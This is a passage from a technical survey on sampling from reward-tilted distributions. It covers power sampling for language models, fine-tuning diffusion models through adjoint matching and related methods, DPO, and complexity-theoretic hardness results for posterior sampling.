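| Metropolis–Hastings, uniform cuts | 70.6% | 67.4% | – |
| Metropolis–Hastings, entropy cuts | – | 71.9% | – |
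| Sequential Monte Carlo | – | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| Best-of-n by average token log-probability | – | – | 67.2% |
| Best-of-n, copying the likeliest openings every 64 tokens | – | – | 70.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on similar problems | 74.0% | – | – |

Token-by-token sharpening, which requires no extra computation, accounts for most of the gain in all three papers. Copying the most likely partial texts does almost as well as sequential Monte Carlo. Talwar and colleagues infer that these methods work by finding probable texts, not by sampling from $p^\alpha$, but they did not test entropy cuts. Zhou and colleagues found that entropy cuts beat best-of-n with token-by-token sharpening in five of six comparisons with similar numbers of tokens. This is evidence of a better search, but not that the chain has converged.

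Convergence to the power target might not be desirable. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to match the target more closely, it ended up producing very short texts, because every extra token lowers a text's probability and raising that probability to the fourth power magnifies the difference. The same training gave the instruction-tuned version the highest accuracy of any method they tried, 78.4%, perhaps because its earlier training had already led it to produce answers of a reasonable length.

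On harder problems, the gain can disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The sampler solved 13.8% of the 2025 problems and 10.0% of those from 2022–2024, while always choosing the most probable token solved 13.3% and 11.1%. Compared with ordinary sampling, the sampler raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Once a text starts to repeat itself, a language model often gives further repetition a high probability, so a reward based on likelihood can favour repetitive text.

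## Training the tilt into the model

The samplers described so far need extra computation for every output, whether for more draws, particles, gradients or revisions. A developer can instead train the model so that its ordinary samples follow the tilted distribution. This takes a lot of computation once, after which each sample takes little more than it did before training.

### Steering as a control problem

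For a diffusion model, the aim is to learn the drift that the h-transform would add. Let the new sampler follow

$$dY_s = \left[b(Y_s) + g\,u(Y_s)\right] ds + g\, d\overline{W}_s,$$

where $b$ is the base drift and $u$, the control, is a function for a network to learn. It may also depend on time. Training looks for the control that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_u[r(Y_T)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \lVert u(Y_s) \rVert^2\, ds\right].$$

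The second expectation is the energy of the control, and it equals the KL divergence of the controlled paths from the base paths if both start from the same noise. In a short time $ds$, both samplers make a Gaussian move with variance $g^2 ds$ in each coordinate, and their means differ by $g u\, ds$. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variances is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, here $\frac{1}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2 ds$. Adding up the steps gives the divergence for the whole paths.

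The objective is therefore reward minus KL again, with whole paths in place of outputs. By the earlier identity, the best path distribution gives each base path the weight $w/Z$. This is the h-transform's distribution, so the best control is $u^* = g\,\nabla \log h$. (The start must not influence the output, which is why *Adjoint Matching* trains with the memoryless noise schedule.)

At the optimum, the penalty on whole paths equals the penalty on outputs alone, because the h-transform leaves the relative probabilities of paths with the same start and output unchanged. In the Gaussian example with base mean 0, base variance 1, reward $-(x-2)^2$ and $\beta = 1$, the best control has an energy of 1.10 nats, which equals the KL divergence of the tilted output distribution from the base one. The mean reward is $-0.78$, and subtracting the energy from it gives $\log Z = -1.88$.

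### Adjoint matching

The obvious way to train $u$ is to simulate the sampler and differentiate the objective through every step. This takes a great deal of memory, and training is often unstable. Adjoint matching turns the problem into a regression. Each round has three steps:

1. Generate outputs with the current model and store their paths.
2. Compute $\nabla r/\beta$ at each output and carry it back along the path, multiplying at each step by the derivative of the base drift. The result, $a_s$, is the effect on the final $r/\beta$ of a small push at time $s$, if the base drift applies from then on.
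3. Fit $u(Y_s)$ to $g\,a_s$ by least squares, treating the paths and the targets as fixed numbers.

To see why this works, differentiate $h$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over base completions. This brings down a factor $a_s$, and dividing by $h$ turns the weighted average over base completions into a plain average over tilted ones:

$$\nabla \log h(y) = \mathbb{E}^*\left[a_s \mid Y_s = y\right].$$

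Once the model is correct, the regression returns the correct control. *Adjoint Matching* proves that this control is the only stationary point of the expected loss.

Plug-in guidance with one simulated completion uses the same gradient but averages over the base model's completions. In the Gaussian example, halfway through sampling and at $x = 0$, base completions average 0 and give a push of 2.83. Completions from the correctly tuned model average 1, where the reward is less steep, and give the exact push of 1.41.

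The paper tested the method on a text-to-image model, with ImageReward as the reward. Two of the baselines, DRaFT-1 and ReFL, follow the gradient of the reward through a small part of the sampling process and have no KL penalty. All methods trained for roughly the same time. HPSv2, a model of human preferences, was not used in training.

| Method | Match to prompt (CLIP) | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
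| Base model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint matching, $1/\beta$ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching, $1/\beta$ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At similar HPSv2 scores, adjoint matching kept more diversity than DRaFT-1. The tilts are extremely strong, though. At $1/\beta = 1{,}000$, a difference of 0.01 in ImageReward changes the odds between two images by a factor of 22,000. The tests measure scores and diversity, so they don't show how close the trained model came to the tilted distribution.

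### Training on samples from the target

If a developer had samples from $p^*$, ordinary denoising training on them would produce the right model, without control theory. Such samples are easy to get in image restoration, where $p^*$ is the posterior distribution of clean images given a damaged measurement $y$. The developer takes a clean image $x$ and simulates a damaged measurement $y$ of it. Among all such pairs with the same $y$, the clean images follow this posterior.

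*DEFT* (Denker, Vargas and colleagues, 2024) uses these pairs to train a small network, typically 4–9% of the base model's size. The base model stays frozen and predicts the noise in an image. The small network also receives $y$ and learns to add the correction missing from that prediction, which is the exact guidance up to a known factor. Neither training nor sampling differentiates through the base model. One network works for all measurements of the same type, so a new photograph needs no new training.

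Denker and colleagues trained their method to fill in missing parts of ImageNet pictures, using 1,000 images and 3.9 hours of training. It scored 0.29 on KID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), while the best sampling-time method in the comparison scored 0.86. With only 200 training images, it still scored 0.40. In a protein task where the output had to contain a given fragment, the method succeeded in 9.2% of attempts, compared with 1.3% for diffusion posterior sampling and 24.5% for a model trained from scratch for the task.

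A general reward comes with no such pairs, so the developer has to produce approximate target samples. Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, repeat a loop that generates outputs with the current model, accepts some of them at random, and trains the next model on the accepted ones. The acceptance probability is $\min(1, W/c)$, where

$$\log W = \frac{r(Y_T)}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \lVert u \rVert^2\, ds - \int_0^T u \cdot d\overline{W}_s.$$

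Together, the two integrals equal the logarithm of the ratio of the path's probability under the base model to its probability under the current model. The sampler computes them as it runs, and the method does not need the reward's gradient. The constant $c$ sets the share of accepted outputs, usually between 10% and 60%.

Without the integrals, the loop would multiply the distribution by $w$ in every round. After $k$ rounds, the distribution would be the tilt with temperature $\beta/k$, and eventually the model would always give the best answer. Simpler methods that keep the highest-scoring outputs and retrain on them have this flaw.

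The table shows the results of the corrected loop on the three answers at $\beta = 0.5$, with unlimited samples, a perfect fit and a 30% acceptance rate.

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After round 1 | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.033 |
| After round 2 | 0.511 | 0.378 | 0.111 |
| After round 3 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 |

Early rounds clip the largest weights at $c$, which keeps enough outputs to train on. By the third round no weight exceeds $c$, and the accepted outputs follow the target exactly. Denker and colleagues prove that, if the fit is perfect, no round increases the KL divergence of the model's paths from the target's paths. They give no rate of convergence. In practice they also penalize the control, which shifts the end point towards the base model.

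Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on single prompts with ImageReward as the reward. Each cell gives the mean reward and then the diversity of 100 images. "Low-rank" means training changed only small added matrices instead of all the parameters.

| Method | "A green colored rabbit." | "Two roses in a vase." | "Two dogs in the park." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.207, 0.154 | 1.130, 0.108 | 0.518, 0.193 |
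| Best-of-6, no training | 1.334, 0.149 | 1.619, 0.121 | 0.970, 0.161 |
| Importance fine-tuning | 1.462, 0.051 | 1.534, 0.077 | 1.010, 0.120 |
| Adjoint matching | 1.706, 0.050 | 1.504, 0.088 | 1.325, 0.132 |
| Adjoint matching, low-rank | 1.435, 0.092 | 1.230, 0.137 | 0.780, 0.162 |

Best-of-6 got about the same rewards as importance fine-tuning, with more diversity on every prompt. The benefit of fine-tuning here is that each image takes one sampler run instead of six.

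Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, also avoid reward gradients, by dividing the tilt into $N$ weak ones. For a weak tilt, the change in the score is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\beta N}\, \mathrm{Cov}(X_0, r(X_0) \mid X_t = x),$$

and each new network learns the previous score plus this term. In the example with data at $-1$ and $+1$, the exact guidance at $x = 0$ is 0.76 in multiples of $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$. A single stage gives 1.00, and ten stages come within 0.03 of the correct value. Pachebat and colleagues tested the method only on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, so it is unclear how errors build up over many stages in a large network.

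### Training deterministic flows

Most recent image models generate without added noise, but the memoryless schedule requires training them with a lot of it. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* removes the noise, so the result is no longer the exact tilt. It also computes the adjoint only for the last few sampling steps, where the optimal control tends to be largest. For FLUX.2-Klein, a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters, this cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds.

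In the table, HPSv2 is the training reward, and coverage measures how much of the base model's range of images the trained model still produces.

| Method | HPSv2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.080 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 0.047 |
| Deterministic adjoint, all 20 steps | 0.382 | 0.262 |
| Deterministic adjoint, last step | 0.413 | 0.376 |
| Last step, sixth-power penalty on the control | 0.470 | 0.139 |

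A correct tilt also loses some coverage, since it makes low-reward images rarer. But the method in the last row keeps about three times ReFL's coverage at nearly the same reward.

Mammadov and colleagues also give up the exact tilt, in favour of the transport target described earlier. Their starting point is a flow map, a network trained to jump from any time on the deterministic path to any later time in one evaluation. Each training step jumps from the starting noise to a random time $t$, from there to a random later time $\tau$, and from there to the output $x_1$. With time running from 0 at noise to 1 at the output, it then computes

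$$\hat V = \frac{r(x_1)}{\beta} - \frac{1-t}{2}\, \lVert u_\tau \rVert^2.$$

Since $\tau$ is uniform between $t$ and 1, the second term is an unbiased estimate of the remaining energy. The network learns to use the gradient of $\hat V$ at time $t$ as its control, and a second loss keeps the long jumps consistent with the new flow. A point on a deterministic path has only one completion, so this method doesn't need to estimate an average of exponential weights.

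On text-to-image generation, the tuned map reached an HPSv2 score of 0.401 in four steps. Adjoint matching scored 0.357 and Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, scored 0.303, both in 50 steps. Diversity was 0.250 for the tuned map and Flow-GRPO, and 0.210 for adjoint matching. The method reached adjoint matching's best reward with 1/47 of the training compute, not counting the compute used to make the flow map. On ImageNet, in one step, the method scored higher than VFM, another flow-map method, on the training reward (0.319 to 0.307) but lower on ImageReward (0.612 to 0.860).

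The large experiments also depart from the theory by using the reward's gradient at the output directly instead of backpropagating it through the map, because this gave better rewards and more diversity.

### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to align chat models, maximises reward minus KL divergence, so its optimum is $p^*$. Text generation starts from a fixed prompt, so it has no starting noise to bias the result.

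In the simplest version, the program samples texts from the current model $q$ and gives each an adjusted reward,

$$r(x) - \beta \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

It then makes texts with an above-average adjusted reward more likely and the others less likely. When $q = p^*$, the adjusted reward is $\beta \log Z$ for every text, so the average update is zero. For the three answers at $\beta = 0.5$, the adjusted rewards start at 0, 1 and 2 and all equal 0.374 at the target.

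Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation in 2023, which needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples. It starts from the definition of the tilt, solved for the reward:

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

A common model of human choice says that a person prefers $x$ to $x'$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(x'))})$. Only the difference in rewards matters, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. Replacing $p^*$ by the model in training gives a loss for each pair in which people preferred $x^+$ to $x^-$:

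$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{q(x^+)}{p(x^+)} - \beta \log \frac{q(x^-)}{p(x^-)}.$$

Minimising this loss gives the distribution tilted by the reward behind the preferences if the choice model is right, the data include enough pairs, and the network can represent that distribution. The data rarely include enough pairs. If they compare only the first and second answers, the loss fixes the ratio of those answers' probabilities at 0.426 to 0.315 but does not determine the third answer's probability.

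### Why training misses the target

Both the control objective and KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*)$. This divergence heavily penalises producing outputs that the target excludes, but only mildly penalises omitting outputs that it includes. Suppose the trained model never gives the third answer, which is the best one, but gives the other two in the right ratio. Its divergence from the target is only 0.30 nats, and its objective is 0.224, compared with 0.374 at the optimum and 0.11 for the base model. The exact optimum includes every answer, but a model whose size or training keeps it from reaching the optimum tends to cover only a few modes.

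Insufficient exploration causes a related failure. The training signal comes from the model's own outputs, so an output that never appears can become more likely only if the model generalises from similar ones. If good outputs have probability 0.0001, 97% of batches of 256 contain none. Denker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding good samples from another source, with suitably corrected weights.

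The third cause is the stopping time. DRaFT and ReFL have no $\beta$, and their optimum is a model that always gives the highest-reward output. Developers stop training while the images still look reasonable, and the resulting model is not necessarily a tilt at any temperature. Methods with a KL penalty have the right optimum, but training also stops before reaching it. On a smaller image model, *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* found that stochastic adjoint matching over all 50 steps raised ImageReward only from −0.66 to −0.08, while using just the last ten steps raised it to 0.49.

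### When to train

Training saves time overall when the total time saved across all the outputs the developer needs exceeds the training time. For filling in missing parts of images, for example, DEFT takes 3.9 hours to train and then 4.4 seconds per image.

| Sampling-time method | Seconds per image | KID | Images before DEFT is faster overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 100.6 | 15.28 | about 150 |
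| RED-diff | 28.3 | 0.86 | about 590 |
| ΠGDM | 10.2 | 4.50 | about 2,400 |
| DDRM | 1.2 | 2.50 | never |

Sampling-time methods are the better choice when only a handful of outputs are needed. They also suit a reward that changes often, because a model trained on the tilt would have to be retrained after each change. If the reward varies predictably, as it does from one photograph to the next, a network that takes the measurement as an input avoids this retraining.

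The developer's access to the model can determine which method to use. Full fine-tuning requires the model's weights, while an added network like DEFT's requires only the base model's noise predictions at each step. A developer who can get only finished outputs has to filter them or, if the interface can continue a partial text, revise them as QAlign does.

None of these methods comes with a practical bound on the trained model's distance from $p^*$, so the trained model alone isn't enough for a developer who needs a guarantee. But the trained model $q$ can supply the draws for rejection or importance sampling, with weights $p(x)w(x)/q(x)$ for text or the path weights $W$ for diffusion. In the three-answer example, the half-trained model after round 2 of the importance loop needs 2.3 draws per exact sample, while the base model needs 26. This works only if the trained model can still produce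 every output that the target contains, including the third answer, because weighting can't recover an output that is never drawn.

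## Which rewards allow efficient sampling and which do not

A target distribution can be infeasible to sample from even if its normalizing constant $Z$ is finite and its formula fits on one line. For some rewards, every sampler is too slow on some base models, unless widely believed assumptions about computational hardness are wrong. For other rewards, some samplers provably reach the target quickly.

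Moitra and colleagues study this question for diffusion models, assuming that the sampler can look up the exact score at every noise level and that all the base model's outputs lie within a distance $C$ of the origin. A sampler counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in $C$, the dimension $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted Wasserstein-2 error. Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that the ordinary diffusion sampler is efficient for the base distribution under these assumptions, so any difficulty must come from the tilt.

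### Linear rewards

Let $r(x) = b \cdot x$ and $v = b/\beta$. The noised target density at $x$ is proportional to

$$\int p(x_0) \exp\left(v \cdot x_0 - \frac{\lVert x - \alpha_t x_0 \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right) dx_0.$$

Completing the square moves the tilt out of the integral. The exponent equals

$$\frac{v \cdot x}{\alpha_t} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\left\lVert x + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t} v - \alpha_t x_0 \right\rVert^2$$

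plus a constant, and what remains inside the integral is the base model's noised density at a shifted point. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x) = \frac{v}{\alpha_t} + \nabla \log p_t\left(x + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\, v\right).$$

The best estimate of the clean output under the target is the base model's best estimate at the shifted point. The sampler needs one network evaluation per step, the same as without a reward, and doesn't have to estimate $h$.

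In the earlier two-point example, the data are at $-1$ and $+1$, the reward is the linear function $(1+x)/2$, and $\beta = 0.5$, so $v = 1$. Replacing $x$ with $x + \sigma_t^2/\alpha_t$ in $\tanh(\alpha_t x/\sigma_t^2)$ gives $\tanh(\alpha_t x/\sigma_t^2 + 1)$, which is the target's best guess from earlier.

Moitra and colleagues first thought nobody had noticed this result, but in their later paper they credit Holderrieth and colleagues (2025) with an implicit version.

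A learned score may be inaccurate at the shifted points because they can lie far outside the range of its training data. In the two-point example, the shift is 0.71 at the halfway point $\alpha_t = \sigma_t$, but it is 9.9 at $\alpha_t = 0.1$, where the noised training data rarely go beyond 2 or 3. Also, many image models run the diffusion on a compressed code instead of the pixels, and a reward that is linear in the pixels, such as brightness, is generally not linear in the code.

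### Positive quadratic rewards

Suppose that $r(x)/\beta = \frac{1}{2}\lVert Bx \rVert^2$, where the matrix $B$ has $k$ rows. The reward then depends on only $k$ linear combinations of the output's coordinates and grows as they move away from zero. The Hubbard–Stratonovich identity, which comes from statistical physics, turns this weight into an average of linear ones:

$$e^{\frac{1}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{k/2}} \int e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 + u \cdot z}\, dz.$$

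Setting $u = Bx$ and multiplying by $p(x)$ shows that the target is a mixture of linear tilts. The tilt for a given $z$ has $v = B^\top z$, and its share of the mixture is proportional to $Z(z)\, e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2/2}$, where $Z(z) = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{z \cdot Bx}]$ is its normalising constant. The sampler of Moitra and colleagues has four steps:

1. Lay a grid over the plausible values of $z$.
2. Estimate $Z(z)$ at every grid point.
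3. Draw $z$ from the grid in proportion to $Z(z)\, e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2/2}$.
4. Draw $x$ from the linear tilt with $v = B^\top z$.

The sampler does the second step by going from 0 to $v$ in $N \ge C\lVert v \rVert$ equal stages. The ratio of $Z$ at the end of a stage to $Z$ at its start is the average of $e^{v \cdot x/N}$ over samples from the linear tilt at the start. The values being averaged lie between $1/e$ and $e$, so a moderate number of samples is enough, and multiplying the ratios gives $Z(z)$. Averaging $e^{v \cdot x}$ directly over base samples would work poorly because rare outputs can contribute most of the average.

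The grid has $k$ dimensions, so the computation grows exponentially in $k$ but polynomially in $d$, and like $\epsilon^{-k}$ as the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks.

Alternately drawing $x$ given $z$ and $z$ given $x$ takes less computation, but Moitra and colleagues point out that the chain can get stuck. For data at $-1$ and $+1$ with $B = 5$, the two points have equal rewards and the target gives each probability $1/2$. But when $x = 1$, the next $z$ is 5 plus standard Gaussian noise, so the next $x$ is almost certainly 1. The chain changes sign about once in two million rounds.

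Moitra and colleagues show that the restriction to small $k$ is necessary. They use MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. The base model puts each node in a random group, and the reward is a large multiple of the number of links between groups, which is a positive quadratic function of the output. Almost every sample from the target is then a best division. MAX-CUT is NP-hard, meaning a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly.

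### Convex rewards that depend on a few numbers

The same approach works for many other convex rewards, those whose graphs curve upwards. Let $r(x)/\beta = f(Ax)$, where $A$ has $k$ rows, $f$ is convex and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $Ax$ has length at most $R$. In general, no exact mixture of linear tilts is available, so Moitra and colleagues sample from a mixture that slightly exceeds the target weight and correct the excess by rejection.

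With $f(u) = 2|u|$ in one dimension, for example, the weight $e^{2|x|}$ is at most $e^{2x} + e^{-2x}$. The sampler chooses one of the two linear tilts in proportion to their normalising constants, draws $x$ from it, and accepts with probability

$$\frac{e^{2|x|}}{e^{2x} + e^{-2x}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4|x|}},$$

which is never below one half.

For a general $f$, the sampler chooses points $u_1, \dots, u_m$ so that every possible value of $Ax$ is within $1/(2L)$ of one of them, and computes the tangent $\ell_i$ to $f$ at each. A convex function lies above its tangents. The tangent at the nearest point is also at most 1 below $f$, because over a distance of $1/(2L)$ neither function can change by more than one half. The log-sum-exp envelope

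$$G(u) = 1 + \log \sum_{i=1}^m e^{\ell_i(u)}$$

therefore lies between $f$ and $f + 1 + \log m$. Its exponential is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so tilting by $G$ gives a mixture of $m$ linear tilts. Accepting each draw with probability $\exp(f(Ax) - G(Ax))$ corrects the mixture to the target, and takes at most $em$ draws on average.

The number of points is at most $(1+4LR)^k$, and the running time is polynomial in this number, $d$ and $1/\epsilon$. The factor $1/\epsilon$ is no longer raised to the power $k$, which improves on the grid method for quadratics. But $f$ includes the factor $1/\beta$, so halving the temperature doubles $L$.

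Plain rejection sampling from the base model takes at most $e^{2LR}$ draws on average, because $r/\beta$ varies by at most $2LR$. The table compares this with the bound on the number of tangents.

| | $LR = 5$ | $LR = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tangents, $k = 1$ | 21 | 201 |
| Tangents, $k = 2$ | 441 | 40,401 |
| Tangents, $k = 5$ | 4.1 million | $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Rejection from the base model, any $k$ | 22,000 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

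The envelope is most useful for strong tilts on one or two properties, while plain rejection has the better guarantee for a mild tilt on five properties.

### Negative quadratic rewards and PARTITION

A mixture of linear tilts always has a weight whose logarithm is convex, so it can't reproduce a reward that peaks in the middle, such as $-(a \cdot x)^2$. Moitra and colleagues prove that the difficulty isn't specific to this technique, because a fast sampler for such rewards would solve PARTITION, an NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_d$ splits into two groups with equal sums. For example, the numbers 3, 1 and 2 do, since $3 = 1 + 2$. Such a split exists exactly when some choice of signs $x_i = \pm 1$ makes $a \cdot x = 0$.

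The base model in the proof picks every sign by a fair coin flip. Each coordinate is then the two-point example, so the exact scores are easy to compute. The reward is

$$\frac{r(x)}{\beta} = -(d+5)(a \cdot x)^2.$$

A solution has weight 1. For any other choice of signs, $a \cdot x$ is a nonzero whole number, so the weight is at most $e^{-(d+5)}$. There are fewer than $2^d$ non-solutions, so their total weight is below $2^d e^{-(d+5)} < 0.01$. If the list has a solution, it has at least two, because reversing all the signs gives another. Solutions therefore have a probability of at least $2/2.01$, or 99.5%, under the target.

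An algorithm can solve the problem by running the sampler once, rounding each coordinate to the nearest sign, and checking whether $a \cdot x = 0$. Rounding gives the wrong point only if the sampler's output is at least 1 away from the correct one. If the Wasserstein-2 error is at most $1/4$, this happens with probability at most $1/16$. The check therefore succeeds more than 90% of the time when a solution exists, and never when none does.

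The result assumes that NP is not contained in BPP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly, and BPP is the class that randomised programs can solve quickly with a small chance of error.

This reward has rank one, meaning it depends on a single linear combination of the coordinates. It is also the log-likelihood of observing $a \cdot x = 0$ in a single measurement with Gaussian noise of variance $1/(2(d+5))$. Restoring an output from one noisy measurement can therefore be intractable, even when the base model's coordinates are independent coin flips. The argument also applies to a language model that writes $d$ random signs.

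However, PARTITION is hard only when its numbers are exponentially large in $d$. With small numbers, the h-function for choosing the signs one by one depends only on the position and the running total, so a table can hold all its values. For 100 numbers up to 1,000, the table has about 20 million entries. The theorem therefore does not rule out a sampler whose running time also grows polynomially with the size of the reward's coefficients, as it does for the convex-reward samplers. Moitra and colleagues think such a sampler is unlikely to exist but have not proved it. The MAX-CUT result has no such gap, because its coefficients are small.

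### Hiding a secret in the base model

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, had already proved that sampling is hard when there are many measurements with moderate coefficients. Their proof uses a one-way function $F$, the kind of function that much of cryptography depends on. It is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given $F(s)$ for a random $s$, any fast program has only a negligible chance of finding an input with the same output.

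Suppose the base model outputs random bits $s$ followed by $F(s)$. Generating such a pair is easy. But if the measurement is $F(s)$, a posterior sample must contain an input that $F$ maps to that value, so a posterior sampler would invert $F$.

In this first attempt, many pairs contribute to the score at intermediate noise levels, and the score may be hard to compute, so the difficulty could lie in the base model instead of the tilt. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by encoding each bit of $F(s)$ in the position of a fine grid. The corresponding coordinate is a Gaussian rounded to multiples of a small spacing, and the grid shifts by half a spacing if the bit changes. Heavy noise blurs the grid away, leaving a simple distribution whose score is easy to compute. Under light noise, a network can identify the nearest grid point. A network of polynomial size can therefore approximate the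 score well at every noise level, so unconditional sampling is provably fast.

If one-way functions exist, posterior sampling for this model takes more than polynomial time in $d$. This holds even for samplers that may fail on 10% of the measurements, so it applies to typical measurements from this base model, not just the worst ones. It also applies to particle methods, which would sometimes need more than polynomially many particles.

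Under the stronger assumption that some one-way function on $m$ bits takes time exponential in $m$ to invert, posterior sampling with $m$ measurements also takes time exponential in $m$. Rejection sampling takes time $2^{O(m \log\log d)}$ on the same problem, so under this assumption no general method could be much faster.

### The assumptions after October 2026

No one has refuted the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. A proof of it would also show that P differs from NP, and in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow still counts P versus NP among the problems AI has not solved.

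The Exponential Time Hypothesis did fall. It said that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many conditions on three yes-or-no variables each, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that take time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. This is far from polynomial, so the results that assume only NP ⊄ BPP or the existence of one-way functions stand. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new method also gives nothing new for Subset Sum, a close relative of PARTITION whose best algorithms still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

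The assumption of exponentially hard one-way functions is more vulnerable to the new algorithms, because finding an input with a given output is itself a satisfiability problem. If each output bit of $F$ depends on a fixed number of input bits, the algorithms invert $F$ on $m$ bits in time $2^{o(m)}$, where $o(m)$ means an exponent that grows more slowly than $m$. Gupta and colleagues suggest functions of this type for a version of their theorem with shallow networks. With these functions, their superpolynomial result still holds, but their exponential one doesn't.

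Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extend the speed-up to any problem whose solutions can be checked in $t$ steps by a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer. Solving such a problem takes time $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$, so no function that such a machine computes in linear time is exponentially hard to invert. For a function that takes $m^2$ steps on $m$-bit inputs, however, the bound is worse than trying all $2^m$ inputs. The theorem of Gupta and colleagues allows any polynomial-time function, so the assumption behind its strongest version is still plausible, though narrower than before.

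The practical loss is small even for the excluded functions. A posterior sampler inverts $F$ with little extra work, so the time needed for inversion is still a lower bound for sampling. Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. However, this hypothesis concerns the hardest formulas, and cryptography needs problems that are hard on average.

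### When posterior sampling is feasible

Negative quadratic rewards can allow efficient sampling when the problem has extra structure. Moitra and colleagues cite a result of Bruna and Han (2024) for the case where measurement noise is small enough. Small noise makes the target closer to log-concave, and standard methods can sample efficiently from log-concave densities, which have a single peak.

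The effect is easy to calculate in one dimension. The earlier base distribution has modes at $-2$ and $2$, each with standard deviation 0.7. The second derivative of its log density is largest midway between the modes, where it equals 14.6. Measuring $x$ directly with noise $\tau$ subtracts $1/\tau^2$ from this second derivative everywhere, so the target is log-concave once $\tau$ is below 0.26. This doesn't contradict the PARTITION result, because there the base model consists of isolated points and one measurement adds curvature in only one direction.

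Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) allow any linear measurement and any noise level but require the base distribution to be locally log-concave. Parulekar and colleagues (2025) drop the structural assumptions and still sample efficiently, but they pursue a weaker goal that does not guarantee closeness to the posterior in total variation or Wasserstein distance. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can guarantee such closeness for every base model.

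### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

Sampling with concave rewards, which include all negative quadratics, becomes feasible under Wasserstein alignment. For each base sample $y$, the method maximises $r(x) - \gamma\lVert x - y \rVert^2$ over $x$. When $r$ is concave, this expression has a single peak, which standard convex optimisation can find.

For the PARTITION reward, Wasserstein alignment has a formula for the optimal point. With the numbers 3, 1 and 2, $\gamma = 1$ and the base sample $(1, 1, 1)$, this point is about $(-0.27, 0.58, 0.15)$, and it lowers the weighted sum $a \cdot x$ from 6 to 0.05. But its coordinates are no longer $\pm 1$, so it doesn't show how to split the list. Wasserstein alignment is easier here because it can leave the base model's set of outputs, while tilting has to find the rare high-reward members of that set.

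The table summarises what Moitra and colleagues and the earlier papers prove for the two targets.

| Reward | Tilting | Wasserstein alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Efficient | Efficient |
| Convex, depends on $k$ numbers | Exponential only in $k$ | Exponential only in $k$ |
| Negative quadratic, rank one | Hard with huge coefficients | Efficient |
| Negative quadratic, many measurements | Hard if one-way functions exist | Efficient |
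| Positive quadratic, high rank | Hard | Hard |

The last entry for Wasserstein alignment refers to a version that limits the distance moved instead of penalising it. For rewards that depend on $k$ numbers, Wasserstein alignment doesn't need convexity, because the optimisation can search a $k$-dimensional grid.

### Worst-case hardness and practice

A hardness theorem rules out a sampler that is fast and accurate for every base model and reward in a class, but it doesn't show that sampling is hard for a particular image model and reward. The proofs use constructions such as data with encrypted messages or rewards with 30-digit coefficients, which are unusual in photographs and in the rewards used in practice. A sampler can fail on these constructions and still work well on practical restoration problems.

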